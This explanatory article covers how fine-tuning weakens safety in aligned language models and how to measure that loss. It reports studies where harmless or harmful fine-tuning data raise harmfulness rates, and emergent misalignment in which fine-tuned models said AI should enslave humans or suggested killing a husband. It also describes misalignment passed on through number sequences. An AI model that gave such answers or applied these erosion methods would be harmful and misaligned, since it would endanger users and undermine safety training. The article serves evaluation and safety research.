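# Measuring the alignment of fine-tuned language models and how fine-tuning erodes it

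## What fine-tuning changes in an aligned model

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a new, usually smaller, dataset. Companies use it, for example, to turn a general chat model into a support agent for one product or a model that writes code in one house style. The starting model is usually aligned, meaning its developers have already trained it to follow instructions, tell the truth and decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour when someone sets out to remove it and also, usually to a smaller degree, when the new data are harmless and nobody meant to affect safety.

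### A model as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the completion and $\pi_\theta$ for the model. The probability of a whole completion is then a product over its tokens:

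$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Here $y_{<l}$ denotes the tokens before position $l$, and $\theta$ denotes the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Refusals come from this distribution, like everything else the model produces. A company may put filters around its model, but the model itself has no separate rule that blocks harmful answers. It assigns high probability to refusals after a harmful prompt and low probability to harmful completions.

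The network's direct output is a raw score for each possible next token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a simplified example, a model with a three-token vocabulary receives a harmless prompt asking how a pin-tumbler lock works. If the logits are 2 for "Sure", 1 for "Here" and 0 for "Sorry", the softmax gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

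### What one training step does

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the training answer. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining, the model's first large training run on general text. The data are different, and developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

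Suppose the training answer to the lock question begins with "Sure". The loss on that token is $-\ln 0.665$, or about 0.41. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the model rises. With respect to the logits, it is the predicted probabilities minus the target, a form Huang and colleagues use throughout their analysis. The target is 1 for "Sure" and 0 for the rest, so the gradient is −0.335 for "Sure", +0.245 for "Here" and +0.090 for "Sorry". Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so if one could apply a step of size 1 directly to the logits, the new probabilities would be about 77% for "Sure", 16% for "Here" and 7% for "Sorry".

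But no one can adjust the logits for a single prompt. A real step changes the parameters,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The same parameters produce the logits for every prompt. A step that makes "Sorry" a little less likely after the question about locks can therefore make it less likely after a request that the model ought to refuse, even though the training data hold no such request. Without this spillover, harmless data would pose no risk to safety.

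Developers keep weight updates small during fine-tuning. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model whose peak learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in supervised fine-tuning. Small updates still add up, so a low learning rate alone doesn't guarantee that a particular behaviour will survive.

Full fine-tuning lets every parameter move. A cheaper and very common alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition to it:

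$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width in GPT-3, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. Across all of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. LoRA restricts the form of the change to each matrix, but it does nothing specific to protect refusals.

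### What alignment training adds

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush and then produced unrelated fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

The recipe behind that difference goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that was helpful (it helps the user solve the task), honest (it does not fabricate or mislead) and harmless (it does not cause physical, psychological or social harm). They first used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by contractors. Next, the contractors ranked several model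 answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers with high predicted reward.

InstructGPT's training method set the pattern for the field. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their own labelers, and not to human values at large. Any measurement of alignment likewise depends on a standard that someone has to choose.

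Preference training usually includes a restraint, and the restraint needs a way to measure how far a model has moved. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Consider a harmful prompt with two outcomes, refuse and comply. The old model $Q$ refuses with probability 0.9, and the new model $P$ with probability 0.6. Then

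$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31.$$

Swapping the two models gives about 0.23, so the order matters, and anyone who reports a KL divergence should state it. A more serious problem for safety work is that KL divergence measures the size of a change in behaviour but not whether the change was for the better. If a model that refuses half the time moves to refusing either 80% or 20% of the time, the divergence from the starting point is about 0.19 in both cases.

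In preference training it serves as a leash. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model near it. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a few high-reward ones. Their own method reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It works directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

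Alignment training is itself fine-tuning. The developer changed the model's parameters with gradient steps, and a later user who fine-tunes the model changes the same parameters in the same way. The later user usually trains with plain cross-entropy loss, which has no term for keeping the model close to the aligned one.

### Harmful, harmless and narrow data

Such experiments use different kinds of training data that are easy to confuse, and evidence about one kind does not apply to another.

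Harmful fine-tuning data show the model complying with requests that it should refuse. Training on these examples directly optimizes for compliance, so a loss of alignment is unsurprising. It is more informative to measure how few examples it takes and how far the effect spreads beyond them. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, and the person doing it does not intend to weaken safety, so any loss of alignment is a side effect. Narrow data cover a single task, and some narrow datasets produce emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour far outside that task. A test made up only of harmful requests can miss this behaviour because it may appear in answers to ordinary questions.

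### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to benign fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models that are now outdated: Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only by uploading data to the company.

Qi and colleagues measured safety with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use that they drew from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 served as the judge (the general term for a person or model that labels completions). It received the policy, the instruction, the answer and a scoring guide, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 answers that scored 5. Qi and colleagues also used the same system prompt (the standing instructions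 placed before the user's message) before and after each fine-tuning run. This precaution matters because the system prompt also affects the rate. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8% under one system prompt and 5.5% under another.

The harmless datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings.

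| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |

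Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2's failures from one prompt in 330 to about 53. Harmless datasets made both models less safe in every model-dataset pairing that was possible. Safety seemed to weaken more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and on every dataset, so an average over all 330 prompts understates the damage in some categories.

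Harmful data did far more damage with far fewer examples. Just ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. The harmful and harmless runs are only roughly comparable, though, because the harmful runs also used more passes through the data and, for Llama-2, different training settings. Such settings affect safety: in the harmless runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse. The LLaVA-Instruct figure is also harder to interpret because that run attached an image encoder to the model.

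Mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Adding 500 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 did no better.

Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may make it less harmless. Their experiments were not designed to tell the two apart.

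The effect persists in later models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer, rise from 0% to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. But fine-tuning doesn't always cause such a collapse. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points below it on safety, or about 3.1 points below if we exclude the base model from before instruction training. One of the eight scored 6 points higher than the original. Four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop in safety.

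A small average drop can also hide a large failure. In a case study in *SafeTune* (2026), the refusal rate of a credit-risk model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions fell by only 4 points on generic benchmarks. But the model refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending, the area in which it would be used, and 96% of its responses to them justified decisions by attributes such as sex or religion. Anyone who fine-tunes an aligned model therefore needs to find out how much alignment it lost and why.

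## Choosing an alignment score

The same fine-tuning run can look harmless on one alignment score and alarming on another. Researchers use at least five kinds of score, which differ in the test prompts, in what counts as a good answer, and in whether they are based on the answers a model produces or the probabilities it assigns to answers.

### The probability of an aligned answer

The most general of them is the alignment score $S$, which Huang and colleagues build on an aligned set $\mathcal{A}$. This set holds every pair of prompt and completion that a stated criterion counts as acceptable. It has to hold pairs because the same words can be right after one prompt and wrong after another. "I can't help with that" is a good answer to a request for a nerve agent and a bad answer to a request for a bread recipe. The score is

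$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \Big[ \sum_{y} \mathbb{1}[(x,y) \in \mathcal{A}] \; \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \Big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of test prompts and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for pairs in the set and 0 for all others. For each prompt, the formula adds up the probabilities of all acceptable completions. It then averages over the prompts. If a model has a 95% chance of answering one prompt acceptably and a 55% chance on another, its $S$ on the two together is 0.75.

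Nobody can compute that sum directly, since a 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible forms. Researchers instead sample some answers and have a judge label them, which introduces sampling error and judge error. The judge's labels define the aligned set, so a different judge means a different $S$. Huang and colleagues used the same formula to measure both safety and sentiment. In their safety tests, the content-moderation model ShieldGemma-9B checked answers against policies on subjects such as hate speech, dangerous content and private data. In another test, a classifier labelled continuations of film reviews as positive or negative, so $S$ measured how favourable the reviews were.

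$S$ counts all unacceptable answers equally, so a slightly careless answer lowers the score as much as a dangerous one. It also doesn't change when probability shifts between acceptable answers or between unacceptable ones.

### Attack success rate

For $N$ harmful prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the attack success rate is

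$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[J(x_i, y_i) = 0].$$

Attack success rate estimates $1 - S$ when it is measured with the same prompts, sampling and judge as $S$. It is so common partly because it needs only a list of harmful requests and a judge. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but people also use the measure after benign fine-tuning.

Because every prompt is harmful, a model that refuses everything, even harmless requests, gets a perfect score of 0%. So does a model that fine-tuning has damaged so badly that it produces only gibberish, if the judge counts gibberish as safe. Small conventions like this can change the score. For example, Huang and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if the first word of the judge's verdict was "No" (no violation), so an answer with a garbled verdict counted as unsafe.

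### Harmfulness ratings from 1 to 5

A rating separates a vague, useless answer to a harmful request from a detailed one. If answer $i$ gets rating $r_i$, a researcher can report the mean rating or the share of answers at or above some cut-off $k$:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[r_i \geq k].$$

Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate is $R_5$, which counts only answers given the worst rating. Huang and colleagues used $R_4$, which also counts answers rated 4, for their misalignment tests on 44 prompts designed to draw out harmful or unethical behaviour.

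*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean of the ratings a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave to answers to 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1.24 before fine-tuning. After training on 100 random school mathematics problems, it averaged 3.42 with full fine-tuning and 3.63 with LoRA. On the same data, Llama-3.2-3B went from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning and to 1.10 with LoRA.

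Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of their LoRA runs on Llama ended at 1.10, which is 0.01 below the starting value. That difference amounts to only about five rating points across 520 answers, so those runs are better read as showing no change.

A mean rating is also hard to interpret. An average of 3.42 could come from a model that gave fully harmful answers 60% of the time and clean refusals otherwise, or from one whose every answer was rated 3 or 4. Distinguishing these failures requires the full distribution of ratings.

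### Skill utility

Springer and colleagues use a different score for their theory. They treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical information. Each skill $i$ has a reference distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$ of prompts and ideal answers. The model's utility for that skill is the expected log-likelihood of those answers:

$$u_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_i}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

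The loss of alignment is the fall in utility from the starting model $\theta^*$ to the fine-tuned model $\theta$, so $\Delta u_i = u_i(\theta^*) - u_i(\theta)$.

This score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of ideal reference answers, so it needs no sampling and no judge. It equals the cross-entropy loss on those answers with its sign reversed, and it changes smoothly as the parameters change.

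Springer and colleagues prove that the utility loss equals an expected KL divergence if the starting model is already ideal, meaning that $\pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) = \mathcal{D}_i(y \mid x)$ on the prompts concerned. The proof takes two steps. Subtracting the two utilities gives

$$\Delta u_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_i} \Big[ \sum_y \mathcal{D}_i(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \Big].$$

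Since the starting model is ideal, $\pi_{\theta^*}$ can replace $\mathcal{D}_i$ in front of the logarithm, and what remains is the definition of a KL divergence:

$$\Delta u_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_i} \big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)) \big].$$

This result is useful because computing a KL divergence requires only the two models. For small parameter changes, the divergence also has a simple form, which Springer and colleagues use to build their geometric theory.

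But no real model is exactly ideal. Even before fine-tuning, the two models that Springer and colleagues tested averaged 1.24 and 1.11 on a scale whose best value is 1. Without the assumption, the loss is a difference between two divergences:

$$\Delta u_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_i} \big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D}_i \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D}_i \,\|\, \pi_{\theta^*}) \big].$$

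Suppose the ideal is to refuse a harmful prompt every time, and treat a refusal as a single possible answer. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the utility loss is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6$, or about 0.41. The KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.23, so it understates the damage. If fine-tuning instead raises the refusal probability to 0.95, utility improves by about 0.05, but the KL divergence is still positive, at about 0.02, because it doesn't distinguish improvement from damage.

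In an appendix, Springer and colleagues replace the assumption with a weaker one, a lower bound on the loss for models near the starting point. This assumption is still strong, because the gradient of the utility must still be zero at the starting model. Otherwise, some small parameter change would raise the utility in proportion to the size of the change, which would violate the bound.

Skill utility also depends on wording. Suppose a model always refuses, half the time with "I can't help with that" and half the time with "Sorry, I won't do that". If the reference answers have the same mix and fine-tuning shifts the model to 10% and 90%, the utility loss is 0.51. This is a larger loss than in the example where refusals fell to 60%, even though the model still refuses every time.

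### Misaligned answers to ordinary questions

Researchers test whether a model brings up harmful ideas unprompted by asking it harmless, open-ended questions and counting the misaligned answers.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used this score in the paper that established emergent misalignment, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code without mentioning security, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

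They then asked it eight questions unrelated to coding. One was what it would do as ruler of the world, and in another the user only mentioned being bored. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested in one answer having him killed.

GPT-4o also served as the judge. It gave each answer a rating $a$ from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and a rating $c$ from 0 to 100 for coherence. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives the cut-offs, which make the score

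$$M = \frac{\text{number of answers with } a < 30 \text{ and } c \geq 50}{\text{number of answers with } c \geq 50}.$$

The coherence rule keeps incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned. If a model has become largely incoherent, however, $M$ can be based on only a few answers, so a report should state how many the rule removed. The alignment cut-off is strict, so a rather nasty answer with a rating of 35 doesn't count as misaligned.

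Three sets of control models help to explain the result:

- Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code.
- They trained others to comply with harmful requests, a procedure often called jailbreak fine-tuning.
- A further group learned from the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class.

None of these models became similarly misaligned. Since the last group was trained on the same code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers.

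The effect doesn't depend on code either. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while continuing number sequences, then removed the instruction from the resulting 14,927 examples. The answers often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on them also gave misaligned answers, mostly when questions were formatted like the training examples. Numbers generated without the instruction had almost no effect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) later found that numbers from a misaligned model could cause misalignment even after every answer containing one of 34 suspect numbers had been removed.

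Rates vary widely between models. Fine-tuning on insecure code had little or no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The table also includes results from a follow-up by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on subtly harmful advice.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Medical advice | 48% |
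| GPT-4.1 | Legal advice | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Security advice | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | Medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal advice | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Security advice | 14% |

The low rates in weaker models are partly due to the questions. When Betley and colleagues required answers as Python code, the rate rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no effect before.

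They also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model with no alignment training. The model answered everything with code, so they put each question inside a small web application for it to complete and raised the coherence cut-off to 95. The absolute rates from this test are doubtful because a harmful line of code can count both as the trained behaviour and as misalignment. But the base model gave far fewer misaligned answers when trained on secure code than on insecure code, so the effect doesn't require alignment training.

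To follow the change during training, the team used two versions of the score that need no sampled answers. One gives the model an aligned and a misaligned answer as options A and B and records the log-probability of the letter for the misaligned one. The other cuts a sentence off just before the word that determines whether the advice is harmful and records the log-probability of the harmful word. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both scores shifted quickly at first whether the training code was secure or insecure, and the models trained on each kind of code separated only after about 40 steps, so an early shift in such a score is weak evidence of misalignment.

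### What the referees disputed

Nature published the referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee recommended acceptance. Another still had substantial reservations after the first revision, several of them about measurement.

This referee thought that eight main questions and 48 preregistered ones were too few. On the preregistered questions, every model except GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of around 3% or less. Betley and colleagues replied that they aimed to show that the phenomenon exists, not to measure its exact size. They pointed to clear differences on two larger benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and Machiavelli, which tests for unethical choices in social situations. They also added results for GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions much more often than GPT-4o did. This is a fair defence of the discovery,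 but it doesn't help someone who wants to use $M$ as a measure, because the rate changes so much with the questions that it can only compare models that answered the same questions.

The referee also asked the team to check the GPT-4o judge against human judgment. The team had tested the judge on a model without safety training, instructed to be either evil or helpful and honest, and the judge distinguished the two. They had also read answers themselves and broadly agreed with the judge, apart from some failures, but their reply gave no rate of agreement. A follow-up by Wang and colleagues used a stricter rubric and still found the effect.

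The team ran GPT-4o at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are. Misaligned answers appeared at every temperature, with no clear trend.

Another worry was that sinister words in the insecure code, such as "exploit" or "payload", might cause the broad misalignment. The evidence against this is strong. "Payload" occurred five times in 6,000 examples and "exploit" never did. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, the vocabulary was the same, but the models did not become broadly misaligned.

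But the referee disputed the interpretation of that control. The referee objected to the idea that a model perceives intent, and suggested that a harmless context in the prompt might simply override the effect. The replies cite later work that found features for a "toxic persona" inside such models. This finding supports the explanation that Betley and colleagues prefer, but the control is consistent with both explanations.

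The referee mainly questioned the paper's novelty. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls refusal, so the referee found it unsurprising that narrow training could remove refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues answered that they were not studying refusals. Their insecure-code models typically still refused harmful requests, while the models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

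The referee also disliked the word "emergent", which has another meaning in the study of complex systems. The team kept it, citing its common use in machine learning for abilities that appear in larger models but not smaller ones.

### One model, several verdicts

Alignment scores can diverge widely. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.6 on every harmful prompt in a test, and the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Refusal is still the most probable choice after fine-tuning, so a test with greedy decoding finds no unsafe answers before or after.

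| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, sampled answers | 10% | 40% |
| $S$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean rating, if refusals get 1 and other answers get 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.23 nats |
| Utility loss, if the ideal is always to refuse | 0 | 0.41 nats |

The KL divergence here is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and it has the starting model first, as in the result of Springer and colleagues. Users who get sampled answers would see four times as many unsafe ones as before, but the greedy test would not detect the increase. The greedy test can also make the end of a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. If the refusal probability then fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy result would jump from 0% to 100%, while $S$ would fall by only 0.02.

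In the small model Gemma-2-2B, Huang and colleagues found a leftover effect of safety training that $S$ cannot detect but a likelihood-based measure, such as skill utility, can. They trained the model to give safe answers and then trained it on unsafe ones until its safety rate was within half a percentage point of where it had started. Judged by $S$, the model was back at its baseline, but it still assigned more probability to the safe answers from the first stage than the original model did. In one run with 1,024 steps of safety training, the average log-probability per token on those answers was −1.041, compared with −1.376 in the original model. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 35% and 25%. The two other runs gave nearly the same figures.

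### Why one number isn't enough

Even a perfect estimate of one score can miss a failure, because alignment consists of several properties and fine-tuning can damage one while leaving another intact. The clearest evidence comes from the controls of Betley and colleagues. Their insecure-code models looked much safer than their jailbreak-tuned models by attack success rate, but worse on open-ended questions.

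Averaging the properties into one score can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 0.99 for refusing harmful requests, 0.98 for honesty and 0.40 for medical accuracy shouldn't be used in a clinic, but its average of 0.79 may look tolerable. Springer and colleagues instead treat alignment as having failed when any critical skill falls below an acceptable level. The weakest skill is therefore the one to watch, but someone still has to decide which skills are critical and what level is acceptable.

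The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of property to measure. Generic tests largely missed the failure of the credit-risk model in *SafeTune*. In the number-sequence experiment, the misalignment was strongest when the question looked like the training data. A low score on standard prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves on other kinds of prompts. A statement such as "alignment fell by 10%" has no definite meaning without the prompts, the method of choosing tokens, the judge and the cut-off.

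### Matching the score to the purpose

The attack success rate is a sensible first measure when deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model. The tester should sample answers at the settings users will get and include harmful requests from the model's own field. Also measuring the share of harmless requests that the model refuses avoids rewarding a model that refuses everything.

Ratings are more informative than a yes-or-no label when the severity of a bad answer matters, as long as the tester publishes how many answers got each rating. If the training data contain bad advice, flawed code or anything else a well-meaning assistant wouldn't write, the test also needs open-ended questions, some in the same format as the training data.

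Skill utility suits frequent checks during training because one pass over a fixed set of reference answers takes little compute and can detect changes too small to appear in a few hundred sampled answers. A fall in utility is a reason to sample and judge some answers, but it doesn't show on its own that the model is less safe, since the model may only have changed its phrasing.

$S$ is the best choice for explaining how training changes alignment. Its criterion is explicit, it varies smoothly with the model's probabilities, and a test with sampled answers estimates it directly. An ordinary safety test can therefore check the predictions of a formula for the change in $S$.

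## Estimating the score before and after fine-tuning

To measure a change in $S$, a tester runs the same test on the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one score from the other. Both scores contain noise from the choice of prompts, the sampling of answers and the judge's mistakes. Training also involves random choices, so the same data could have produced many different fine-tuned models. A measured fall of five points may therefore be due to chance rather than real damage.

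### The procedure

1. Fix the test before training. This covers the prompts, the system prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit for answers and the chat template, which is the text and markers that a program wraps around each message before the model reads it. Check that no test prompt appears in the training data.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model.
3. Fine-tune several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the order of the training examples and other random choices.
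4. Sample the same number of answers to the same prompts from every fine-tuned model.
5. Have one judge label all the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Have people label some of the answers from each model as well.
6. For each prompt, subtract the starting model's share of acceptable answers from the fine-tuned model's share, then average these differences.

Evaluators need to choose the prompts in advance because the choice can determine whether the score rises or falls after fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. The resulting model was safer than the starting model on one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, a subset of BeaverTails.

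Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds an easy check: test the same model twice and confirm that the difference is close to zero. Kaplan ran this check on 40 combinations of model and settings, with questions about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. But scores for the same unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, so it's best to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same instance.

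### How many prompts

If a tester asks $N$ independent prompts once each, the standard error of the measured score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}},$$

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 200 prompts and a safe rate of 90%, that is about 4 points, so the interval runs from 86% to 94%.

Suppose the fine-tuned model then scores 85%. That lies just outside the interval, but the second score has an error of its own. If each model answered a separate set of 200 prompts, the fall is 5 points with an interval of 6.5 either way, so the test hasn't resolved it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 90% to 85% (80% power), each model needs

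$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 680 \text{ prompts.}$$

Giving both models the same prompts lowers this number. Some prompts are harder than others for both models, and with separate sets one model may get more of the hard ones by luck. With the same set, that luck largely cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the remaining noise into a part from the choice of questions and a part from sampling answers. With $K$ answers per prompt from each model, the variance of the measured change is

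$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{d}) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}_x[d(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[v(x)]}{K}\Big).$$

Here $d(x)$ is the true change on prompt $x$, and $v(x)$ is the variance from drawing one answer from each model. Drawing more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the starting model always answers safely on 80% of the prompts and has a 50% chance of answering safely on each of the rest. Fine-tuning lowers that chance to 25%, so $S$ again falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The two terms are then 0.01 and $0.0875/K$.

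| Design | 95% interval around the 5-point fall, with 200 prompts | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, one answer each | ±6.5 points | about 680 per model |
| Same prompts, one answer from each model | ±4.3 points | about 306 |
| Same prompts, five answers from each model | ±2.3 points | about 86 |

The gain depends on how the damage is spread across prompts. If fine-tuning instead changed the responses to one prompt in 20 from always safe to always unsafe, the last design would need about 210 prompts.

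Sampling extra answers to each question usually helps. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of ability and found that noise from sampling answers typically exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must score 11 points apart to differ significantly in an unpaired test. Pairing the results by question and averaging over several answers together reduce that gap to between 2 and 4 points. Results on alignment tests are similar. In six of Kaplan's comparisons, randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability. Larsen (2026), cited in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), found that changing the sampling seed or temperature switched a model between safe and unsafe answers on about a quarter of prompts.

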